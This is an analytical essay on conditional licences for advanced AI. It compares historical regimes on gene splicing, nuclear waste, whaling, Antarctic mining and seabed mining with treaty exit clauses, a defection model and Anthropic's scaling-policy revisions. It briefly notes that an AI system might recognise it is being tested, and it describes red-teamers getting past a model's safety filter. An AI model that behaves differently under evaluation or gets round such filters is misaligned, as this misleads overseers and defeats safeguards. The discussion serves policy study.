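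Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to use DNA copied from human tissue but had no suitable laboratory. In September 1978 the team flew to England to work in a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British government's centre for research on biological weapons defence. Rat material contaminated their samples, so the work produced rat insulin.

Genentech avoided using human tissue. Its partners at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles assembled the insulin genes from chemicals. The rules for human tissue were strict mainly because a mixture of unknown fragments might include a virus or a harmful gene, and a gene of known sequence made in a test tube could not contain one undetected. Time's *With a little help from E. coli* describes how the scientists put separate genes for insulin's two chains into a weakened laboratory strain. The company announced its success in September 1978.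 The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the original guidelines were binding only on research that NIH supported, so a private company was not legally required to follow them.

Regulation only partly explains why Genentech won. Stern attributes its success mainly to focus, since a start-up could work on one product while the university teams also had to train students and answer general scientific questions. But the chemical route did prove to be a legitimate way round the condition. The insulin reached patients in 1982 and was the first commercial health product of recombinant DNA technology, according to *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983).

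NIH loosened the rules before anyone had met the hardest condition. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut bacterium. In a test paid for by NIH, researchers working in a P4 laboratory put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into weakened *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice and found that they hardly ever passed on the infection. In January 1979 NIH greatly eased its guidelines for K-12. The *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*, published by the National Library of Medicine, attributes this to a growing realisation that the experiments did not pose the hazards scientists had feared. NIH exempted most experiments with K-12 over the next few years and seems never to have certified an EK3 system.

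Of the five cases, this one best supports the view that an unobtainable licence can be an honest burden of proof. NIH said what it did not know, funded research on the hazard and relaxed the rules when the results were reassuring. It could do so because the guidelines had no evidence trap. Researchers were allowed to create the feared organism under maximum containment and see whether it did harm.

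Two features of the case should make an AI regulator cautious. First, NIH's advisory committee consisted largely of working biologists, whose field would benefit from looser rules, and NIH was the main sponsor of the research. The committee seems to have been right about K-12, but an AI agency with the same structure would be harder to trust. Second, the mouse tests were straightforward to interpret because a bacterium cannot recognise that it is being tested, whereas an AI system might.

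### Reactors in California and a place for their waste

California's legislature passed its condition in June 1976, the same month as the NIH guidelines. Under the law, the state's energy commission may not certify a new nuclear power station until it finds that the responsible federal agency has approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste, which is mainly spent fuel. The commission must then report its finding to the legislature, and either house can reject it by majority vote within 100 legislative days.

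No utility could meet the condition because nobody had permanently disposed of such waste anywhere. Power stations kept their spent fuel in pools of water, and later also in steel and concrete casks, but this is storage, which somebody has to keep guarding. Utilities could not pay to solve the problem themselves either, since permanent disposal was the federal government's job. The condition does not require a working repository to exist when the commission makes its finding, as long as the technology has been demonstrated and approved.

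The legislators had a tactical reason to act in June 1976. A few days later, Californians were due to vote on Proposition 15, a harsher ballot measure that would also have limited existing reactors, and the new law gave undecided voters an alternative. Voters rejected the measure by about two to one. The law's official purpose was economic. If the country had nowhere to put spent fuel, a power station might have to shut when its storage was full, and customers would pay for an idle plant.

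The law survived a challenge by Pacific Gas & Electric and another utility because of this stated purpose. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors, so a state ban based on safety would have been invalid. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the US Supreme Court accepted the economic explanation and upheld the law. The judges declined to look for a hidden motive, reasoning that legislators vote for the same statute for different reasons and that a state could stop new reactors anyway by finding them uneconomic.

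The ruling matters for critics who call such an AI licence a disguised ban. A court may well accept the purpose that legislators put on record, even when everybody knows that some of them wanted something else, so these critics could lose even if they are right about the motive.

San Diego Gas & Electric, which planned a station called Sundesert near the Arizona border, was the first developer to run into the condition. In January 1978 the energy commission found that nobody had yet demonstrated a means of disposal. The legislature refused to exempt Sundesert, and the company gave up the project that year. The condition did not apply to California's existing stations or those already under construction.

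In 1982 Congress passed a law requiring the federal government to start taking the nuclear industry's spent fuel by January 1998, and in 1987 it chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. The Department of Energy applied for a licence to build the repository in 2008. Nevada's politicians fought it, the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application, and Congress stopped funding the project.

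The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still completed their safety review in 2015. They found that the design met most of the requirements, including those for containing the waste over the very long term, but they did not recommend a construction permit, partly because the department lacked the necessary land and water rights. The engineering had advanced a good deal since 1976, but the federal approval that California's condition depends on was no closer.

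The law was still in force in 2025, although legislators had tried several times to repeal it or exempt small modern reactors. Finland has built a deep repository for spent fuel, but this would not satisfy California's condition, which requires approval by the United States.

Other states had copied the condition, and some have since repealed or narrowed it. Wisconsin repealed its version in 2016, Kentucky in 2017 and West Virginia in 2022, and Illinois narrowed its version in 2023 to allow small reactors. Nobody had found a place for the waste in any of these states, but legislators had come to want nuclear power because of climate change, jobs or the demand for electricity. A government could likewise drop or narrow the conditions of an AI licence if it decided that it needed the technology, whatever the state of the evidence.

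### Whaling after a scientific review

The International Whaling Commission is a body of governments that sets catch limits under a 1946 convention. In July 1982 it voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The rule required the Commission to keep it under review on the best scientific advice, carry out a comprehensive assessment of whale stocks by 1990, and consider setting limits above zero.

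Whalers had nothing to apply for under this rule, so it was a moratorium with a promised review. The obstacle was partly scientific, because the Commission's earlier method of setting quotas needed figures that scientists did not have, such as how fast each stock could grow. Whalers had repeatedly caught more than the stocks could sustain, partly because scientists disagreed about the numbers and governments chose the most convenient estimate.

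The governments that voted for zero catch limits had different aims. The 1946 convention was meant to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way, and the 1982 text seems to describe a pause for better science. But some supporters already opposed all commercial whaling. Australia had closed its last whaling station in 1978 and then adopted a policy of opposing whaling worldwide. These governments could all vote for the same paragraph, much as people with different aims could sign the 2025 superintelligence statement.

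By the early 1990s, a little late, the Commission's Scientific Committee had developed the Revised Management Procedure. It calculates catch limits using only past catches and regular surveys of whale numbers, allowing for errors in both. If a stock is below 54 per cent of its estimated original size, the catch limit is zero. The scientists tested the method by simulating 100 years of whaling on a computer, with deliberate errors in the data, to check that it would still protect the whales.

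In 1993 the Commission did not adopt the procedure, although its scientists had unanimously recommended it. Philip Hammond, the British chairman of the Scientific Committee, resigned in protest. He asked what the point of the committee was if governments treated its advice with such contempt.

A year later the Commission accepted the procedure but decided not to use it until governments had also agreed on a system of inspection and observation. This was reasonable, since Soviet fleets had secretly killed tens of thousands more whales than they reported. Negotiators worked on the system for over a decade, arguing about who should pay, how to trace whale meat and whether whaling for research should continue, and reached an impasse in 2006. The Commission has never set a commercial quota above zero under the new procedure.

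The voting rules help to explain this, because the Commission can change catch limits only with three quarters of the votes cast for or against. In 1982 supporters of the moratorium had 25 of 32 votes, or 78 per cent, which was just enough. Lifting it would also take three quarters, so nine of those 32 governments, if opposed to all whaling, could have kept it in place indefinitely even if the other 23 would have accepted limited whaling.

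Some whaling countries did not wait. Norway had lodged a formal objection in 1982, so under the convention the zero limits did not bind it. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and sets its own quotas for minke whales with a version of the procedure that the Commission had declined to use. The procedure is therefore in use, but by a single government and without international inspectors.

Japan had objected too, but it withdrew its objection in the 1980s because the United States threatened to restrict Japanese fishing in American waters. It then caught whales under an exception for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. Four years later Japan proposed a committee on sustainable whaling and an easier voting rule. The Commission rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27, which gave Japan 40 per cent of the votes when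 it needed 75. Japan left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

The moratorium greatly reduced commercial whaling, and several species have recovered well. But it failed as a promise that good science would lead to permission, because a scientific method that satisfied the Commission's own experts changed very few votes. It also lost the Commission its influence over Japan. A company or government deciding whether to sign up to a conditional ban on AI could reasonably ask what would stop the same thing from happening to it.

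### Antarctic minerals and the licence that nobody ratified

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 contains no rules on mining. In the 1970s the oil crisis made governments wonder what lay under the ice and the surrounding sea, and the treaty's members agreed to hold off on mining while they negotiated rules. In June 1988, in Wellington, they adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities, which would have created a licensing system.

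Under the convention, nobody could mine unless there was enough information to judge the environmental effects and those effects were judged not to be significant. Safe technology had to exist, along with the capacity to monitor the site and respond to an accident. A commission of governments had to open an area by consensus before a company could apply to explore it, so any one member could block the opening. The parties also had to conclude a separate agreement on liability for damage.

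Nobody could have met these conditions in 1988. No company had drilled for oil commercially on a continental shelf where icebergs scrape the seabed and the sea freezes for much of the year, and no one could have cleaned up a large spill there. Companies had little interest in trying, because geologists had found no deposit worth the cost. Decades of work might have made it possible to meet the technical conditions, but engineering could not make a government join the required consensus.

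The negotiators said they wanted rules before anybody made a discovery, because agreement would be much harder once there was money at stake. Christopher Beeby, the New Zealand diplomat who chaired the talks, and other supporters argued that the convention would protect the continent better than no rules. Environmental groups replied that a licensing system implied mining was acceptable in principle, and that companies would start prospecting and then press for permits. Campaigners for an open ban on superintelligence now say much the same about AI licences.

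Two spills in 1989 helped the environmental groups. In January the Argentine supply ship *Bahía Paraíso* ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and spilled fuel near a penguin colony. In March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* caused a far larger spill in Alaska. The convention could take effect only if the countries that claim Antarctic territory ratified it, and that year Australia and France refused. They proposed a complete ban instead. Support for the convention collapsed, and no country ratified it.

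The members signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection, usually called the Madrid Protocol, in October 1991. Its Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources other than scientific research. It is an open prohibition, but it has detailed rules for lifting the ban:

1. At any time, the treaty's full decision-making members, called consultative parties, can change the ban by unanimous agreement.
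2. Fifty years after the protocol took effect, which means from January 2048, any consultative party can call a conference to review it.
3. At that conference, a change needs a majority of all parties, including three quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991. It takes effect only when three quarters of the consultative parties have ratified it, including every one of the 1991 group.
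4. The ban stays until a binding legal system for deciding whether mining is acceptable, and on what terms, is in force.
5. If a change adopted at the conference has not taken effect within three years, a country may give notice and leave the protocol two years later.

The United States had refused to sign without a way out of this kind. Nobody can use it until the 2050s, and the rules contain no test of whether mining has become safe.

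This is the only one of the five cases in which governments replaced a licence with an explicit ban. The ban has held since it took effect in 1998, and no member has openly proposed lifting it. But it has been easy to keep because mining in Antarctica would still lose money, so it provides little evidence about whether a ban on the most profitable product of the decade would hold.

The Antarctic mining licence attracted signatures but no ratifications, because people who disliked mining saw it as an invitation to mine. Everybody accepted the open ban once it had a review date and a way to withdraw. This also goes against a common assumption about wording. Legislators may expect a conditional licence to attract more signatures than a ban, as the polls on AI suggest.

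### Mining the deep seabed without a rulebook

Potato-sized lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on parts of the Pacific floor, about four kilometres down. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national waters is the common heritage of mankind, and nobody may mine it without a contract from the International Seabed Authority. The Authority has issued about 30 contracts to explore, but commercial mining requires an exploitation contract with an approved plan of work. The Authority has never issued one, because its members have not agreed on the rules for exploitation.

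Here the obstacle was the lack of rules. A company could not design its operation to meet limits on noise, sediment or damage that nobody had set, and it did not know what royalty it would owe. The Authority's 36-member Council has to adopt such rules by consensus. Scientific knowledge is also limited. Most of the animals in the area with the best deposits have no scientific name yet, and tracks from a test in the 1970s are still visible.

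The drafters had expected members to stall. The United States and other industrial countries refused to join the convention in the 1980s, partly because they feared the Authority would keep their companies out. To reassure them, governments revised the mining part in a 1994 agreement. Under that agreement, if a country's company intends to apply for an exploitation contract, the country can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider the application and provisionally approve a plan of work based on the convention and whatever rules exist.

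The voting rule also favours the applicant. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan of work, the Council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its groups of members. A minority of the Council could therefore get a recommended mine approved, whereas a minority in the whaling commission can keep the ban in place.

In June 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru triggered the two-year rule on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed in July 2023 with the rules unfinished. The Council then aimed to finish them in 2025 and missed that date too. Members disagreed about whether having to consider an application meant having to approve it. A growing number of governments, around 40 by the end of 2025, called for a moratorium, a precautionary pause or a ban.

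The wait did produce evidence. In 2022 the Authority allowed the company to test a collecting machine, which picked up a few thousand tonnes of nodules while scientists measured the effects. Biologists later found about a third fewer animals in the machine's tracks. Supporters and opponents of mining both cite these tests. The dispute became better informed, but nobody could obtain a licence using this evidence because the Council had not decided how much damage it would accept.

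In 2025 The Metals Company gave up waiting and turned to the United States, which never joined the convention. A 1980 American law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies to mine the international seabed. Congress intended the law to be temporary, until a treaty was in force for the United States. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up these permits, and the company's American subsidiary applied a few days later. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said that mining without the Authority's permission would break international law, and other governments also objected.

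At the start of 2026 no company had a commercial permit to mine the international seabed from either NOAA or the International Seabed Authority. NOAA had just changed its procedure so that a company could apply to explore and mine in one step, while the Authority's members were still negotiating their rules. Even with a NOAA permit, a company would have to sell or process its metal in countries that belong to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and some of them might refuse it.

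The two-year rule was meant to stop the Authority from blocking mining through inaction. Members found room in the wording to delay, so the rule put pressure on them but didn't get anyone a licence. It also gave the company a public deadline that the Authority had missed, which helped the company argue for the American route. The European governments that stalled on genetically modified crops faced a trade panel that could rule the delay undue. No one has yet brought the seabed delay before a tribunal with similar power.

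### The outcomes compared

| Case | Kind of condition | Did anyone meet it? | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1976 | Technical, judged by NIH and its committee | EK2 yes, within about a year. EK3 apparently never. | NIH relaxed it from 1979 because the hazard looked smaller than feared |
| Reactors in California, 1976 | Technical, but with federal approval and a possible veto by the legislature | No | Still in force in 2025; several other states dropped or narrowed theirs without anyone meeting it |
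| Whaling, 1982 | A scientific review, then three quarters of the votes | The scientific part, by the early 1990s | Never lifted; Norway and Japan set their own quotas |
| Antarctic minerals, 1988 | Technical, plus consensus to open an area | No, and no country ratified it | Replaced in 1991 by an open ban, with a review possible from 2048 |
| Deep-sea mining, rules pending since 1994 | Agreement on rules, by consensus | No | Still waiting at the start of 2026, when one company had turned to US law |

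The gene-splicing rule is the only one that officials relaxed because of evidence, and the only one that a single agency could change. Where several governments or a legislature had to consent, technical progress did not lead to permission. This suggests that an AI developer should consider who decides as carefully as what it must prove. A numerical risk limit judged by an agency resembles the NIH's gene-splicing guidelines, while a requirement for strong public buy-in, or for governments to agree to lift a compute cap, is closer to the whaling case.

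The pattern is only suggestive, because the cases differ in many other ways. Gene splicing was cheap to test and the results were reassuring, while whaling was a small industry that many voters outside the whaling countries disliked. If the mice had fallen ill, NIH might have kept its rules for decades, and nobody would cite them as a condition that worked.

Five cases could not establish a rate even if someone had drawn them at random. In none of them did an applicant get permission by meeting the strictest condition as first written. By the same calculation as for clean safety tests, the highest success rate p that fits this record at 95 per cent confidence is

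p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

So the record would be compatible with developers succeeding almost half the time. The five cases are also not a random sample, because a search for licences that nobody could obtain finds the long, famous disputes and misses conditions that industry met after a few years of complaint.

A search for licences that nobody ever obtained would miss the American limits on car emissions. In 1970 Congress required cuts of about 90 per cent in the main pollutants from new cars within five or six years, and a manufacturer could not sell a model without a certificate that it complied. No carmaker knew how to make the cuts. The companies won several delays and one of the limits was weakened, but catalytic converters appeared in 1975, and by the early 1980s new cars met the original standards for two of the three pollutants. The companies stood to lose a huge market, their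 engineers could see roughly what to try, and the law did not require a vote to approve the result.

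## What happens when the conditions start to look met

The hardest years for a licensing law would probably begin when a promising safety method appeared. An AI developer could not show that the method worked by taking a measurement, as a carmaker could with a catalytic converter by measuring the exhaust. Until such a method appears, the law does little harm, because a refusal only stops systems that few careful people want built. Once some experts think the method works, each refusal may also hold back safe products, and people who backed the law for different reasons start to disagree.

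That period could last a long time. Suppose that in 2032 Harrow's engineers are 90 per cent sure that their new system is safe. The one in ten chance that they are wrong is ten million times Russell's yearly limit of one in 100 million, but many investors and some governments would find 90 per cent good enough.

### Treaties that do not say when they have succeeded

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, looked for guidance in the clauses on ending treaties about other large dangers. None of the eight entries in his survey states when a treaty ends because governments have achieved its aim. The clauses mostly cover governments that want to leave before then.

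| Treaty | How long it runs | Notice a government must give | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, then until a party gives notice | Two years, with no reason needed | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first, now indefinite | Three months, citing extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed it, and withdrew in 2003 |
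| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months, citing extraordinary events | Nobody has left, but governments accuse each other of cheating |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1985 and 1987 | Unlimited | One year, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
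| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months, citing extraordinary events | It expired, and so has its latest successor |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States has left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | One year, citing extraordinary events | Nobody has left, and no nuclear-armed state has joined |

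In four of the eight cases, a government gave notice and was the sole judge of whether its reasons were good enough. The United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal.

Leaving out an exit clause would not solve this. Under the general law of treaties, a treaty without one ends only when all its parties agree. A single government can leave if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that they can. It can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks the most likely such change is that a country outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI. A government could hardly make the same plea because AI had become safe, since the drafters of an AI treaty would have foreseen that possibility.

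### Finke's standards and his five-year proposal

Finke imagines a limit on training compute that the NATO countries and China have signed. A few countries outside it have some ability to build advanced AI, and no signatory can switch off another's chips, so governments comply mainly to protect their reputations. Whenever somebody meets a relaxation condition, the limit rises a little. He judges the possible conditions by four standards:

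- *Accuracy.* The condition should show whether the risk has really fallen. It should do so even if companies work to meet it in letter only, or if opponents try to keep the limit after the danger has passed.
- *Verifiability.* Everyone should be able to tell whether somebody has met the condition, from evidence that all the signatories trust.
- *Preservation of sovereignty.* A government should keep a plausible way out in case its own view of AI changes.
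- *Precedent.* Governments have more confidence in a type of condition that has worked before.

He ranks them in roughly that order, except that sovereignty comes before verifiability. The ranking assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He then grades seven options:

| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
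| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness, such as safety research | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions for later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

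No option scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. The only accurate one is progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's readiness for the effects of AI. Experts would argue more about whether anybody had met this condition than about any of the others.

The grades for an absence of incidents look too high. Finke points out that people may disagree about whether an AI system or its user caused some harm, which makes the condition hard to verify. Somebody who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents on purpose. And a few years without incidents under the limit would be little evidence of what would happen if it were lifted.

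His own recommendation is to leave the conditions for later. Governments did something similar for the ozone layer, where the Vienna Convention committed them to research and the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years afterwards. Finke would impose the limits on AI immediately and postpone only the rules for lifting them. His proposed agreement works as follows:

1. The compute limit takes effect, and the parties set up an organisation to write the relaxation conditions.
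2. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
3. After five years the parties decide whether to accept the conditions.
4. If they cannot agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
5. A party may leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke bases the four-month notice period on construction times. He supposes that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories would have time to respond. The notice period is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would drop the right to withdraw.

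Having the parties approve the conditions later protects them from a body that turns out too strict or too lax. But under Finke's wording, the agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree on conditions or an extension. A government that wanted to build freely could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait. The burden of proof would then shift from those who want to relax the limit to those who want to keep it. In the whaling commission, by contrast, the ban stays when governments disagree.

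### Rivals, disputed evidence and better algorithms

Under any of these designs, one party is likely to qualify before the others. American models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average, according to an estimate that Finke cites. If an American company satisfied the condition first, China would have to accept evidence that gave its rival a head start. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, China could veto any relaxation. Chinese scientists might find real faults in the evidence, but American officials could not easily tell an honest objection from a strategic one.

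The same thing could happen inside one country. If Harrow qualified first, its competitors would have good commercial reasons to ask the agency for another year of tests. A rule that the first successful applicant must share its safety method would weaken those reasons, but it would make the method less profitable to develop.

When the evidence is open to dispute, the most optimistic party has the greatest influence. Suppose five governments each have a one in ten chance of wrongly concluding that AI is safe enough to build, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is

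1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

So a group of fairly careful governments would still have a two in five chance of a mistaken departure. Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It is less severe if the governments share their evidence and compare their reasoning before any of them acts.

Finke also expects companies to put a great deal of effort into satisfying a condition, regardless of its purpose. Even a test done in good faith can make a condition look met when it isn't. In 2025 Anthropic paid testers to try to get past a filter meant to stop its model from giving dangerous information. After about 3,000 hours, none of them had got harmful answers in all ten test cases, so a licence condition based on that test would have looked satisfied. But when the company opened a challenge to the public, several people got past the filter on every question within five days.

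A fixed cap on training compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Assume that each year developers need only a third as much compute to get the same capability. This is close to an estimate by Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. After three years, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would produce what had previously taken

10²⁷ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

To hold capability steady, governments would have to cut the cap to about 3.7 × 10²⁵ over those three years. More companies could afford a run of that size, so inspectors would have more of them to watch.

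Scher and colleagues make the same point about their own treaty, which caps training compute at 10²⁴ FLOP. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If training efficiency tripled each year, developers could train an equally capable model under the cap after about 15 months. The treaty's restrictions on algorithm research would slow these gains, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect new algorithmic ideas than to count chips.

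The build-up makes relaxing the cap more dangerous. If governments raised it from 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ FLOP after three years, developers would have a hundred times more compute and algorithms 27 times more efficient. The new systems would be equivalent to ones 2,700 times larger than the largest that existed when the cap began, and nobody would have tested anything in between.

### When leaving pays

A simple model shows how these pressures affect a government or company that is deciding whether to stay. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The party compares building the system now, in breach of the agreement, with waiting for a licence. It leaves if

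qW − (1 − q)L − S > dᵀ × W/2.

Here q is the probability the party assigns to building being safe. W is its gain if building is safe, and L is its loss if building is unsafe. S is the sanction other parties would impose. T is the number of years until a licence arrives, and d is the yearly discount factor, which makes later gains worth less. The right-hand side contains only half of W because rivals would also get licences and share the gain.

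Solving for q gives the belief above which leaving pays:

q = (L + S + dᵀ × W/2) / (W + L).

With W = 100, L = 200, S = 10 and d = 0.9, the results are:

| Expected wait for a licence | Leaving pays if q is above |
|---|---|
| No licence will ever come | 0.70 |
| 10 years | 0.76 |
| 5 years | 0.80 |
| 1 year | 0.85 |

Suppose a party is 80 per cent sure that building is safe, and waits because it expects a licence next year. If the examiner then announces that the review will take ten years, the party leaves the regime, although it has learned nothing new about the technology. Growing confidence in safety therefore strains the regime most when reviews lag behind it. A faster examiner helps even if it sometimes refuses a licence, as long as the applicant can expect a fair decision on its next attempt.

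Raising the sanction S from 10 to 40 also helps, lifting the first threshold from 0.70 to 0.80, but the size of the feared loss matters more. If the party thinks losing control of AI would be a hundred times as bad as success would be good, so that L is 10,000, it stays until it is 99 per cent sure, even if it expects no licence.

L covers only the party's own loss, which is a serious flaw in its reasoning from everyone else's point of view. Suppose the rest of the world would lose ten times as much and gain nothing. With the original numbers, building would then be worth the risk for the world as a whole only above

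q = 2,200 / 2,300 ≈ 0.96.

Between 0.70 and 0.96, leaving can pay for the party while it harms the world on average.

Among other things, the model leaves out that others would probably follow once one party leaves, which makes leaving less attractive to a party that thinks ahead. It also assumes that the licence certainly arrives after T years and that building is safe by then. If the party expects a licence only when the system really is safe, the thresholds fall slightly, to 0.74 for a ten-year wait and 0.82 for a one-year wait.

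### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has faced a similar situation with a condition it set for itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, linked levels of dangerous capability to sets of safeguards. If its models reached a new level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training or delay release.

The first upgrade went roughly as planned. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model would be of little help to people trying to make biological weapons, so it activated stricter safeguards. Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic and later led the rewrite of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company would not have made its models as hard to misuse without something like the policy.

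Anthropic had not defined the next level in detail, but people generally understood that it would require the company to protect its models from state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought models might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without halting development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

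The measurements were also becoming doubtful. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published a new version of the policy without the pledge to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

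- Models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
- Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness, so a pause was unlikely to lead to rules for everyone.
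- No company could meet the highest requirements alone. The announcement cites RAND's judgement that its top security level is currently impossible.

Anthropic could have defined the next level to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the purpose of the policy. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

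Karnofsky gives another reason, which is relevant to any licence. Declaring that a model had crossed the next line could have done Anthropic great damage, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

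Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and turned the harder ones, including protection from state-level theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it grades in public. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one such goal, which was to build a system that finds ways past the company's biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme together. The company set a deadline of January 2027 and declared the goal complete in October 2026. Achievable goals seem to get work done, but meeting this one does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

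Critics mainly objected that people had relied on the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise, but argues that breaking it will make other companies and governments less willing to trust such promises. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had earlier told a doubter that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But he thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though it should answer for the broken promise.

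The pledge was looser than many people believed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They write that the old policy started with strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if others did not match them, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards, which it strengthens if others do or if it has a clear lead. Both versions depend on competitors, but Anthropic now needs a reason to strengthen its safeguards rather than a reason to weaken them. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a commitment that Anthropic would not have kept. They still note that the company will largely be assessing its own work.

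Anthropic loosened this condition because it was about to constrain the company, which saw no way to meet it, not because safety had improved. In the model, T had become very long. A law would remove the company's best argument for loosening the condition, since its rivals would have to stop too, and would move the decision to an outside examiner. But the examiner would face much the same pressure as Karnofsky did, with far more money at stake, and would have the same ambiguous evidence.

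Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone its next model shows that a company can still wait without a binding pledge. No incident prompted the delay, and the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

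Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and this significantly hurt the company. The six-week pause probably does not qualify, although Amodei considers it substantial in an industry whose American leaders are often only a few months apart. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected much harm.

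### Five remedies compared

*Staged permits* shorten the wait, because a developer can get a first, small permission soon instead of a full licence in ten years. They also avoid a sudden jump when governments lift a cap. But a regulator that counts only compute would allow bigger steps than it intended. If efficiency triples every year, a permit that triples compute after a six-month review raises effective compute by

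3 × √3 ≈ 5.2 times.

Seven threefold steps would raise compute about 2,200 times, but effective compute about 102,000 times. To keep each step to a threefold rise in effective compute, the regulator could let compute grow only 1.7 times per review. Defining the steps by what the last system could do in tests would be better, although those measurements are less certain than a count of operations.

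*Deadlines for decisions* also shorten the wait, and they stop officials from blocking an application by ignoring it. The law must specify what happens when the agency misses the deadline. If the applicant gets its licence automatically, as drug companies could in 1960 unless the FDA objected within 60 days, a slow or underfunded agency will approve dangerous systems. If nothing happens, the deadline has no force. The members of the seabed authority missed theirs, and one company turned to American law instead. A better rule for AI would require the agency, by the deadline, either to approve the application or to refuse it and name the missing evidence. If the agency did neither, the applicant could go to court. The burden of proof would stay with the developer, who would at least know what to work on.

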